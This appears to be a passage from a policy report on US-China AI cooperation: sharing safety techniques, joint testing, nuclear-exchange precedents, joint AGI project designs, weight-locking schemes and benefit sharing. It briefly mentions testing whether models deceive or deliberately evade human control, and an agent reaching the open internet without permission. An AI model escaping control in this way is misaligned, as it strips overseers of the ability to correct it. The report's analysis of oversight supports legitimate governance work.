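The leader has the technique and will use it either way, which cuts the risk from its own programme from 10 percentage points to 7.5. If it shares the technique, the follower's risk falls by the same amount and the total is 15%. Both sides become 2% more capable, so the odds of winning stay the same, and the leader can expect

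0.85 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10) = 62.05

If the leader keeps the technique secret, the total risk is 17.5%, but only the leader gets the extra capability. Secrecy is worth more than sharing only if that 2% edge raises the leader's chance of winning from 70% to above about 72.5%. So small an edge seems unlikely to do that unless the race is very close, so Sheehan's example holds up on these assumptions.

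The argument is weaker if the follower's programme isn't very dangerous. If that programme accounts for only a tenth of the original risk, secrecy is the better choice once it raises the leader's chance of winning above about 70.5%. A large American lead makes a 2% edge matter less, but Chinese models may then also be too weak to cause a disaster, which would leave less to gain from making them safer.

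The comparison also depends on what "2% more capable" includes. Bucknall and colleagues note that safety advances can make a system more suitable for use. An army may hold back targeting software until it works dependably, for example. American planners would then see the safety improvement as a military gain for China, even if the model scored only 2% higher on a general ability test.

China might also respond to a safer model by taking more risks. If its developers sped up until the risk from their programme was back at 10 percentage points, the leader would have given up its edge without reducing that risk.

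No single figure reliably measures how safe a model is. A model that gives fewer dangerous answers in a test isn't necessarily less likely to break out of a test environment. Officials would therefore have to judge each technique by what it does. An alarm that warns staff when an AI agent reaches the open internet without permission would be a good candidate for sharing, since it could help prevent another Hugging Face incident without making the agent better at its work. A training method that makes agents follow long instructions more reliably would be a poor candidate, even if its inventors called it safety research.

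### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which American and Chinese institutions already have similar views in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two researchers independently judged whether the overlap on each subject was strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

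| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor performance in unusual conditions; bias; models that people can't explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
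| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries may test for different things even when they use similar words. American documents address whether AI makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. A benchmark from a Chinese state think tank covered hazardous chemicals, but initially listed them as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass that test by refusing to discuss a chemical, but an American tester would also want to know how much the model could help someone who got around the refusal.

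Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. They would leave ordinary product safety to technical standards bodies. Governments can agree on which dangers to test for, and on what result should cause alarm, without showing each other how to run the tests. The recommendation is therefore consistent with the higher risks that Bucknall and colleagues find in evaluations. Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both papers.

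The American half of the comparison is out of date. Of its 189 passages, 161 come from executive branch documents, and the study relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese safety standard it draws on also went through significant revisions during the study. The overlaps are still useful suggestions for an agenda, but a negotiator would need to check them against current policy.

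Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-authors. These figures classify authors by the country of their institution, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American. No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 appears to be available, so it is hard to tell whether the latest restrictions and travel warnings have reduced collaboration.

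### One team, parallel work or shared tests

To find out whether advanced models could deliberately evade human control, the two governments could form one team, run parallel studies and exchange the results, or exchange only their test methods.

A joint team would learn the most, because its members could watch the same experiment and argue over what it meant. They would need access to the model, the testing system and probably each other's best methods for drawing out hidden abilities. Chinese members might also need American technology licences. Bucknall and colleagues think a participant would struggle to misuse a shared model entirely unnoticed, but that is unlikely to reassure a company with a valuable model.

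In parallel work, each country would test models at home and send the other its findings. This would protect each country's secrets, but neither would see the other's underlying evidence, and a government could leave out an embarrassing result. The two countries could partly address this by starting with the same published model, such as a Chinese one. American and Chinese testers could run an agreed experiment on it separately and see whether the results matched. Each country could then use the method privately on its unpublished models. The other would still have to take those later results on trust, but both would know that the method worked.

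Exchanging only test methods would reveal less than exchanging results, since a government could describe how it tests for deception without naming the models that failed. But if the methods included the exact questions, a developer could train its model to pass them without making it any safer. The two sides would do better to exchange the reasoning behind a test and a few sample questions, and keep the full set private.

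Sheehan favours what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons and share selected information about threats and good practice. If technical exchanges looked too risky, officials could instead discuss more broadly how they approach testing. He argues that this doesn't require trust, because detailed conversations can show whether the other side understands a danger even if they can't prove that it will act. China can also offer years of experience running a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models.

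Sheehan wants to keep these talks separate from bargaining over export controls, because he thinks safety work done half-heartedly, as a concession, would fail. Keeping them separate will be harder while trade negotiators run the dialogue.

Parallel work looks like the best starting point for most AI problems. Researchers can copy software and repeat an experiment in another country within days, so they have less need to share a laboratory than scientists who depend on one rare machine. Unofficial meetings could settle the details of early experiments. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into such dialogues and having American national laboratories help run them.

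### The laboratory exchanges

American national laboratories have worked with rivals before. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials feared that Russia would lose control of its nuclear weapons, materials and experts. To help prevent this, the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working directly with Russian weapons institutes. Los Alamos scientists also did fusion research with their Russian counterparts. Much of the security work continued for about two decades, until relations broke down over Ukraine.

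Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, went to China in March 1994 to see whether it needed similar help. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". A senior Chinese weapons scientist was eager to continue and told him, "we are writing a paper together, and today we finished the introduction."

The two countries already had a successful civilian exchange, in which the US Energy Department had trained Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards since 1984. Safeguards are methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material so that nobody can secretly divert it. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and Hecker credits their group with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. Safeguards were a nearly ideal subject for rivals to share, because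 better accounting makes nuclear material harder to steal without making a bomb more powerful.

Contacts between weapons scientists were riskier, and the Americans used them to learn about China's programme. On his 1982 visit Agnew collected rock samples from the test site for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried shock waves. In 1990 five Americans, three of whom had ties to intelligence analysis, toured the site and other weapons facilities. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused.

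The exchange with China's weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of espionage. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on advanced American warheads and had used scientific visits to gather secrets. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, spent nine months in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him. He admitted mishandling classified information but was never convicted of spying.

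Hecker rejects the view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through "grand theft" from the United States. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before the exchanges began. These tests are good evidence that China could build powerful weapons without American help, but they don't show whether it later stole designs for smaller, more advanced warheads, which was the committee's main charge. Hecker helped to build the exchange, so he has a personal stake in its reputation.

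The civilian work lasted longer and later expanded into preventing nuclear terrorism. The two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. Stanford University ran its own technical programme with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which Brandt and Hecker (2023) describe in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*. The civilian safeguards work was separate from contacts between weapons scientists, which probably helped it survive the scandal. An AI exchange could copy this by using civilian testers and published models and leaving military systems to other talks.

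Although the nuclear work was civilian, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. American and Chinese experts still met unofficially at the centre near Beijing in July 2026. The safeguards training remains useful to China because Chinese specialists can apply it without American help. An AI test that each country had learned to run for itself would also remain useful if official cooperation ended.

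## Joint development of advanced AI

If American and Chinese scientists can test an AI model together, they could in principle also build one together, but neither government has announced a plan to do so. The existing designs for joint development come from researchers, and the evidence about how they might work comes mostly from international efforts in atomic energy, satellites, space flight and fusion.

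A shared project could help rivals because both would get the finished system on the same day. Neither would fear that the other would get it first, so neither would gain by skimping on safety to save time. The drawback is that each country would be funding and teaching its main competitor.

### What the partners would have to settle

Location matters because a government can seize anything on its territory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest a country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both powers. But Singapore is short of land and electricity, which is largely why it stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. American suppliers also now need a licence to ship advanced chips there.

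The United States and its partners would supply nearly all the best hardware, even if the two countries had equal control. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, has no substitute for the machines it buys from the Dutch company ASML. China could contribute money, engineers and some chips of its own, and also a great deal of electricity, but only if some of the data centres were in China. Because chips become outdated quickly, Washington could weaken the project without formally leaving it, by holding back the next shipment.

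The staff could work for the project itself or for companies. Hausenloy and colleagues want the project to hire scientists under rules like those for secret military work, with background checks, monitoring of their private lives, prison for leaks and a ban on similar work after they leave. Each scientist would see only part of the research. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the British research organisation Forethought, proposes that the project instead pay one or more companies to build the AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies already know how to build advanced AI, but all three are American or American-owned, so China would be helping to pay for a system built by its rival's industry.

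The weights need the strictest protection. If the technology allows it, Forethought proposes encrypting them and dividing them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The partners would also have to decide how to divide the votes, who could use the finished system, whether their armed forces could use it, and whether national projects could continue. If both countries kept their own projects, each would be tempted to reserve its best people and ideas for its own. If both closed them, the shared project would have a monopoly, and each government would want proof that the other had really stopped.

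### Four designs

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, was the first to call for a "CERN for AI", according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Marcus wanted an AI laboratory on the same scale that would share its results worldwide and have enough money for ambitious basic research. Others have since used the name for quite different projects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) takes CERN as a model for a body that would work only on safety.

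*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that adversaries could join a CERN for AI. Each would invest a little, see what the other did and then invest more, holding money back if it became worried about the project's safety or security. This could work well for money, because neither side would risk much at each step, but less well for knowledge, which neither side can take back after sharing it. The paper also warns that such a body could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that there is no widespread agreement on how to govern it.

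CERN's member countries pay according to national income, have one vote each, do no military work and publish their results. Publication suits particle physics, but a joint AI project that published the weights of the world's most capable model would make it available to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse it.

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The founders would invest in the project, share its profits and stop training the largest models outside it.

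Under Forethought's plan, the United States would make most decisions, while its partners would have a real say over a few major ones, such as when to release a model. Forethought argues this makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse to allow that. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder either, which Forethought hopes would make China more likely to join. Forethought describes the work as unfinished and doesn't currently plan to take it further.

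Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to build advanced AI. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded. The United States and China could lead its creation, and all other countries could join. Many countries would accept the ban on outside projects, but few would take part in the most sensitive research. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that the ban apply to training runs of 10^24 operations or more. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute. Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would agree to any of this.

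The fourth design comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The United States and China keep separate projects and regulate their own companies, but each publishes how it trains its models and lets the other check. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, compares the contact he has in mind to the Allied effort in the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff talked constantly about who would do what. He made the comparison in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

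In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader proposed going further and permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Such observers would make it harder to hide work in those laboratories, but another reader replied that if a laboratory discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn the method and each could use it in secret.

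| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Two open national projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | One or more shared centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | One secure site in a neutral country | Each country's own |
| Chips and power | Members' contributions | Members, with the US project first in line for chips | Members, who would also control chip sales | Each country's own |
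| Staff | The centre's own and visiting scientists | Companies under contract | The consortium's own, after vetting | National companies, perhaps with foreign observers |
| Weights | Unsettled | Divided among the founders | Inside the secure site | Each country's own |
| Votes | One per country, if it copies CERN | By investment | Unsettled | None in common |
| Use of results | Civilian research, if it copies CERN | Commercial, with limits | Safe results for all members | Each country decides, within the deal |
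| National projects | Continue | Members stop the largest training runs | Banned | Continue under agreed limits |
| China's place | Possible member | Invited, but not as a founder | Possible co-leader | One of the two main parties |

Some proposals exclude China from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, one of which is a public-private partnership for the United States and its allies.

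### What China's votes would be worth

Intelsat for AGI is the only one of the four designs with detailed voting rules, and they would give China very little power. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. All countries that had kept to the rules would together receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. An ordinary decision would need a simple majority, so the United States could make it alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

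If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. Even if China bought the whole 23% and every other outside country sided with it, their combined 33% couldn't block the founders. China would have influence only if the founders disagreed. If two of them voted no, for example, the United States might need Chinese votes to reach two-thirds.

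At first, China's position would be even weaker. Before the project sold any of the 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 shares, more than two-thirds. Only the need for five other founders to agree would restrain the United States. China might still join for the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but it would have almost no control.

American allies accepted similar terms in the original Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964, only two years after Congress passed a law to create a global satellite system. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return, they received a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and contracts for their companies if the companies'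 bids were competitive.

The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that it would always have more than half. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes to come from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. On certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members couldn't agree within 60 days, and the Europeans could then no longer block a decision.

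Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the United States at 40% of the votes. The Europeans had accepted American control at first partly because they expected to be in a stronger position when they renegotiated.

Intelsat is good evidence that a technological leader can work with its allies, but much weaker evidence that it can work with a rival. The United States created Intelsat partly to win influence that might otherwise go to the Soviet Union, and it avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because it feared Soviet delays. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a small competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Europeans considered threatening to build their own system but realised that they lacked the technology. China already has a strong AI industry, so it has less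 reason than the Europeans had to accept similar terms.

### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

MAGIC's closest precedent is an American plan from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. A group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power official, proposed an authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous steps from mining to making plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, developed much of the plan.

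The group didn't believe inspection alone would work, because a country with its own plants could always claim they were for peaceful purposes. If the authority alone could run such plants, the discovery of any other would be evidence of cheating. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory wouldn't gain a monopoly, because its rivals would have plants on theirs.

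Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and keep its bombs until the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. It had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. The United States would have kept its monopoly during the transition and strongly influenced when the transition ended. Countries friendly to Washington would have outvoted Moscow in the authority, and foreign inspectors would have gained access to Soviet industry. The Soviet Union would also have had to give up the bomb programme it had already begun. In December a United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by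 ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Rendall and colleagues expect a monopoly on advanced AI to face some of the same obstacles. China would probably join as the weaker party, and it would suspect that the United States had designed the rules to stay ahead. Agreement might be easier in one respect than in 1946, when one side already had the bomb and was asking the other to do without it. Neither country has superintelligence now, so both would be giving up the chance to build it. But the American lead in chips could still cause the same quarrel over who had to stop first.

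### Space, fusion and clean energy

The United States has worked more successfully with rivals on projects that didn't require it to share its most sensitive technology.

| Project | Contributions | Access to technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | The United States and the Soviet Union each paid for and flew their own spacecraft | Each side shared what the other needed for docking | One successful mission, and no further American-Russian docking until 1995 |
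| International Space Station, from 1998 | The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada supply modules, equipment and services | Each partner keeps control of its own parts | Crews have lived on board without a break since 2000 |
| ITER fusion reactor, from 2006 | The European Union pays about 45%. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay about 9% each, mostly in parts | All members can use inventions made in the project | Still under construction and many years late |
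| US-China Clean Energy Research Center, from 2009 | A planned $150 million over five years, half from each country | Each side kept what it brought, and contracts covered joint inventions | The governments renewed it once and then let it lapse |

For Apollo-Soyuz, engineers designed a docking system that the United States and the Soviet Union could both use without either learning how the other's rockets worked. The partners in the International Space Station depend on each other. The Russian section has the engines that keep the station in orbit, and the American section provides most of the electricity. This helps explain why they kept working together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is not a partner and has built its own station.

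Two countries couldn't each build half of an AI model and keep their half secret, because a model's abilities depend on all its weights together. They could divide some of the supporting work, such as preparing data, supplying power and writing tests, but someone would still have to train the model as a whole.

ITER, a fusion reactor being built in southern France, shows that the United States and China can belong to the same large technical project. The United States left the early project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. Members mostly contribute parts instead of cash, which gives each country's companies work and experience, but parts from factories around the world have to fit together. The members first hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but the schedule they announced in 2024 has research starting in 2034. Governments can tolerate such delays because fusion power isn't yet a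 large business, but a government that thought its rival was close to superintelligence would be unlikely to wait.

The Clean Energy Research Center is the best precedent for handling intellectual property. American and Chinese universities, laboratories and companies worked together on electric vehicles, cleaner coal and efficient buildings. Each research group agreed on a plan for who would own what before it began work. Participants kept the technology they brought and owned what they invented alone, and the plan covered anything they invented together.

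These rules made companies more willing to take part, but much of the research was done in parallel in the two countries and produced few jointly owned inventions. A company could join without contributing its most valuable technology. Withholding such technology would be much harder in a project to build the most capable AI, because the project's success would depend on the methods that companies most want to protect.

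### A lock with two keys

In one hypothetical arrangement, the United States and China train a model in a data centre in a third country. The data centre stores the weights in encrypted form. Each government holds one key, and nobody can load the model without both. The host country provides the building, guards and electricity.

This gives each side a veto over everything the model does. For instance, Beijing could withhold its key until Washington lifted a tariff. To limit such bargaining, the partners could approve harmless uses such as medical research for a year at a time, and require new consent only for further training, public release or military work. They could also let either side stop the model alone in an emergency, but require both to agree before restarting it.

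If one country withdrew, neither could unlock the weights, but the staff would go home knowing how they had built the model. Suppose the United States was 12 months ahead of China before the project began. After two years of working together, the Americans could build a similar model at home in six months, while China, with fewer chips, would need ten. The American lead would have shrunk from 12 months to four, even though the weights stayed locked. Washington would expect to lose this much of its lead by joining, and Beijing would know that the United States could still leave and finish a similar model first.

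The partners could choose different rules for what happens to the weights.

| Rule when one side leaves | If the United States leaves | If China leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay locked | It has a similar model in six months, four months before China | China needs ten months, four more than the United States | The side that can rebuild faster has a stronger threat to leave |
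| Both sides get a copy | Both have the model at once, but the United States has more chips to run it | The same | A weaker partner could join in order to leave with the model |
| The side that stays gets the weights | China has the model, and the United States needs six months to catch up | The United States has the model, and China needs ten months to catch up | Each side has a reason to make the other leave first |

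The third rule discourages withdrawal most, but the partners would have to define withdrawal carefully. If the United States stopped sending chips and China then recalled its scientists, each would say the other had withdrawn. The host would also need sealed copies of both keys to give the missing one to the country that stayed, and both governments would have to trust the host not to use them.

The deadlock would end if the host held a third key and any two of the three keys could open the weights. But the host would decide every dispute between the United States and China, and both would put pressure on it. Either country would probably refuse this arrangement if it expected the host to favour the other.

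Encryption also protects the weights less while the model is running, because the chips have to work with unencrypted numbers. Someone with physical access might find a way to copy the weights. Processors that hide the numbers from their operators would help, but China would have to trust the chips' designer, which would probably be American.

Forethought's design has a similar lock shared by nine founding countries, six of which would be needed to unlock the weights. The United States could therefore neither unlock them alone nor stop the other eight from doing so. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the US government tried to take control of those in the United States once they had produced AGI.

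The AI Futures Project proposes letting each country disable the other's new data centres if their agreement collapses. Alternatively, both could build them in third countries, the US in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. The aim is to return both countries roughly to where they started. Otherwise, Kokotajlo explains, they would resume racing with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute, and the race would be faster than the one they had avoided.

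A reply on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan says too little about how governments would settle a dispute before they destroyed part of each other's economy. This is a serious gap. Smaller steps would make the threat more believable and less dangerous. For example, the partners could begin with a joint inquiry, then shut down one data centre for a month, and resort to destruction only after a complete breakdown.

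### Leaks, delays and too much power

Secrets would be hard to keep in any joint project. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that even a shared laboratory for safety research could spread technology with military uses, and recommends strict security and choosing members carefully. Careful selection would not reduce the risk if the country most likely to misuse the technology were a founding partner.

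Hausenloy and colleagues are more confident about secrecy. They point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Dividing the research into compartments would slow a spy down, and might be enough if the partners needed to protect a discovery for only a few months.

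Forethought accepts that an international project could be slow and bureaucratic enough to fall behind its competitors, or to make mistakes that lead to a loss of control. It proposes keeping the founding group small and limiting the number of decisions that need wide agreement. This would work less well if China were an equal partner, because the decisions China cared about most would be the ones on which the two governments disagreed. Delay would give researchers more time for safety if members had really stopped their own work outside the project, but otherwise it would give members a reason to leave.

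A successful project could also give its members enormous power. Forethought thinks that a group of democracies would be less likely to become a dictatorship than one country acting alone, because each member would insist on protection against the others, but concentrated power is still one of its main worries about its own plan. The AI Futures Project prefers to let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability, so that nobody has a monopoly. A joint project run only by the United States and China might protect each from the other while leaving every other country dependent on both. Opening membership to other countries would reduce this danger only if they had real votes.

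Leaving China out would make a project quicker and easier to secure, but Forethought acknowledges that it could lead to racing or conflict. Its study of Intelsat suggests a compromise in which a few founders get full access to the technology and a wider group, which could include China, joins later with less access. But China would have little reason to stop its own work in return for partial access to the project's technology.

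Finally, a joint project could speed up AI more than it improved safety. Forethought's proposed project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would arrive sooner, but accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause when it needed to. That depends on the competitors staying behind. If China remained outside the project and responded by spending more, the United States and its allies would have less time before AGI and still not be free to pause.

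MAGIC's slower approach avoids the larger training runs. Its researchers might instead learn to get the same abilities from smaller models that are easier to understand, but Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if those methods leaked, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make them much more powerful. They therefore propose reviewing research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. This would make the project safer but give those countries less in return for joining.

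## Sharing the benefits of advanced AI

A country that agrees not to build the most advanced AI could receive part of what its rival gains from building it. This kind of *benefit sharing* is less demanding for two rivals than a joint project, because the country that builds the system can keep its laboratories and model weights to itself. The US and Chinese governments have announced no such arrangement, so the evidence comes from proposals and older bargains over nuclear technology and vaccines.

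### What one country could give the other

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups ways to share AI's benefits by stage of production. A country can share what goes into AI (chips, data, skilled people), the use of finished systems, or the money those systems earn. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) also includes sharing a say in decisions about how to develop and use AI.

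Justen also distinguishes benefit sharing from *power sharing*, which changes the relative strength of the giver and the receiver. Sharing a new cancer drug would be benefit sharing, while sharing a copy of the best American model would be power sharing. The distinction is not sharp, since a receiver given enough money could use it to gain power.

The table ranks six forms of benefit sharing for a Chinese receiver and an American giver, with 1 as the highest. The rankings are rough judgements about amounts that Washington might conceivably offer.

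| Form | Value to China | Military risk to the United States | Can Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, such as weights, training methods or chipmaking machines | 1 | 1 | No |
| Compute, in the form of newer chips | 2 | 2 | It can only stop later deliveries |
| A binding vote on how the United States develops or uses AI | 3 | 3 | Only by breaking the agreement openly |
| Shares in American AI companies | 4 | 5 | By freezing or seizing them |
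| Supervised use of American models | 5 | 4 | At once |
| Cash | 6 | 6 | It can only stop later payments |

The main difficulty with offering China benefits in exchange for restraint is that the benefits it most wants are largely the ones the United States is least willing to give. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), said that China truly cares about access to technology and the easing of export controls, and he expected Washington not to compromise on either.

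Cash ranks last because China already has a great deal of it and can't use it to buy chips that Washington forbids it to have. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer money to goods of equal value, since they can spend it on anything. That is a good argument for giving cash to a poor country.

Shares in American AI companies are the most promising exception to the pattern. They could become very valuable if AI transformed the economy, and they need not carry voting rights or access to technical information. They would also give China a reason to want those companies to succeed, or at least not to sabotage their data centres.

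Washington could finely control the risk of giving China access to American models. Justen suggests offering a narrow model, such as one for medicine, or a general model that is one to three generations old. The United States could filter dangerous answers, monitor how people used the model, and limit its speed or the number of copies running at once. But each restriction would make the offer less attractive. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China, so even ordinary access would be a concession. However, China has capable models of its own and might not give up much for an old American one. It might give up more for the products of a secret American model, such as new drugs, which Washington could share without sharing the model.

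### Three purposes

Governments have at least three reasons to share benefits, and a payment that suits one may suit another badly.

The country leading in AI may offer to share benefits in exchange for the follower's restraint. This works only if the follower values those benefits more than what it gives up, and if the leader can stop sharing when the follower cheats. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share makes losing the race less damaging, so the follower has less reason to take risks to win.

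*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers some support for this. It models three companies that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of a disaster. In one version, removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between their racing speed and the speed they would choose together, but only 39% if the companies already take the whole shared risk into account. With different starting assumptions, the figures are 69% and 20%. The model covers companies, not states, and removes the prize completely, which no likely payment to China would do. Still, it suggests that sharing the winnings could slow a race noticeably even if neither side came to care more about safety.

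Dennis and colleagues warn that giving AI technology to a trailing country could narrow the gap and tempt that country into a race it would otherwise have thought hopeless. Sharing money or medicines would carry less of this risk than sharing chips.

A leader may also want to compensate a rival for falling behind, so that the rival doesn't feel compelled to attack or steal. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. The leader would have to share benefits in a way it can't easily stop, because the follower will need them most when it has the least power to demand them. American control over model access is therefore useful for trading access for Chinese restraint, but it is a serious flaw if Washington is trying to reassure Beijing.

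Fairness to other countries is a separate matter. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It contrasts a family of London surgeons who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. Its five arguments draw on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where people are born, the shared history of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy.

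Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that no single argument proves the whole case for sharing AI's benefits. The human rights argument, for instance, is strong while people lack food or medicine but weakens once they have enough. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions another argument, that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share the gains. This argument applies to China as well as to poor countries.

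Using benefits as a bargaining tool can conflict with sharing them fairly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests using AI resources and technology to persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. But if a sick person in Kenya has a moral claim to an AI-designed drug, that claim doesn't depend on whether Kenya's government signed. Dennis and colleagues also worry that powerful countries could threaten to withdraw benefits to force weaker ones into policies against their interests. Governments could reduce this conflict by sharing basic goods such as medicines unconditionally and attaching conditions only to extras such as chips.

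### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known plan for sharing AI profits, proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. Companies would sign while such profits still looked unlikely, when the promise would cost them little.

The donation works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher brackets of profit. The brackets depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

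| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profit in this slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. That would be about $49 each if it were divided equally among 10 billion people, so the money would probably do more good if it went mainly to the poorest or to those who had lost their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of recipients open.

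They also estimate what signing would have cost a company in 2019 that had a 1% chance of such profits. If the company owed $488 billion a year forever once it earned them, the promise would have an expected present cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. This estimate multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. An ordinary 10% discount rate, which divides by 1.1 instead, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

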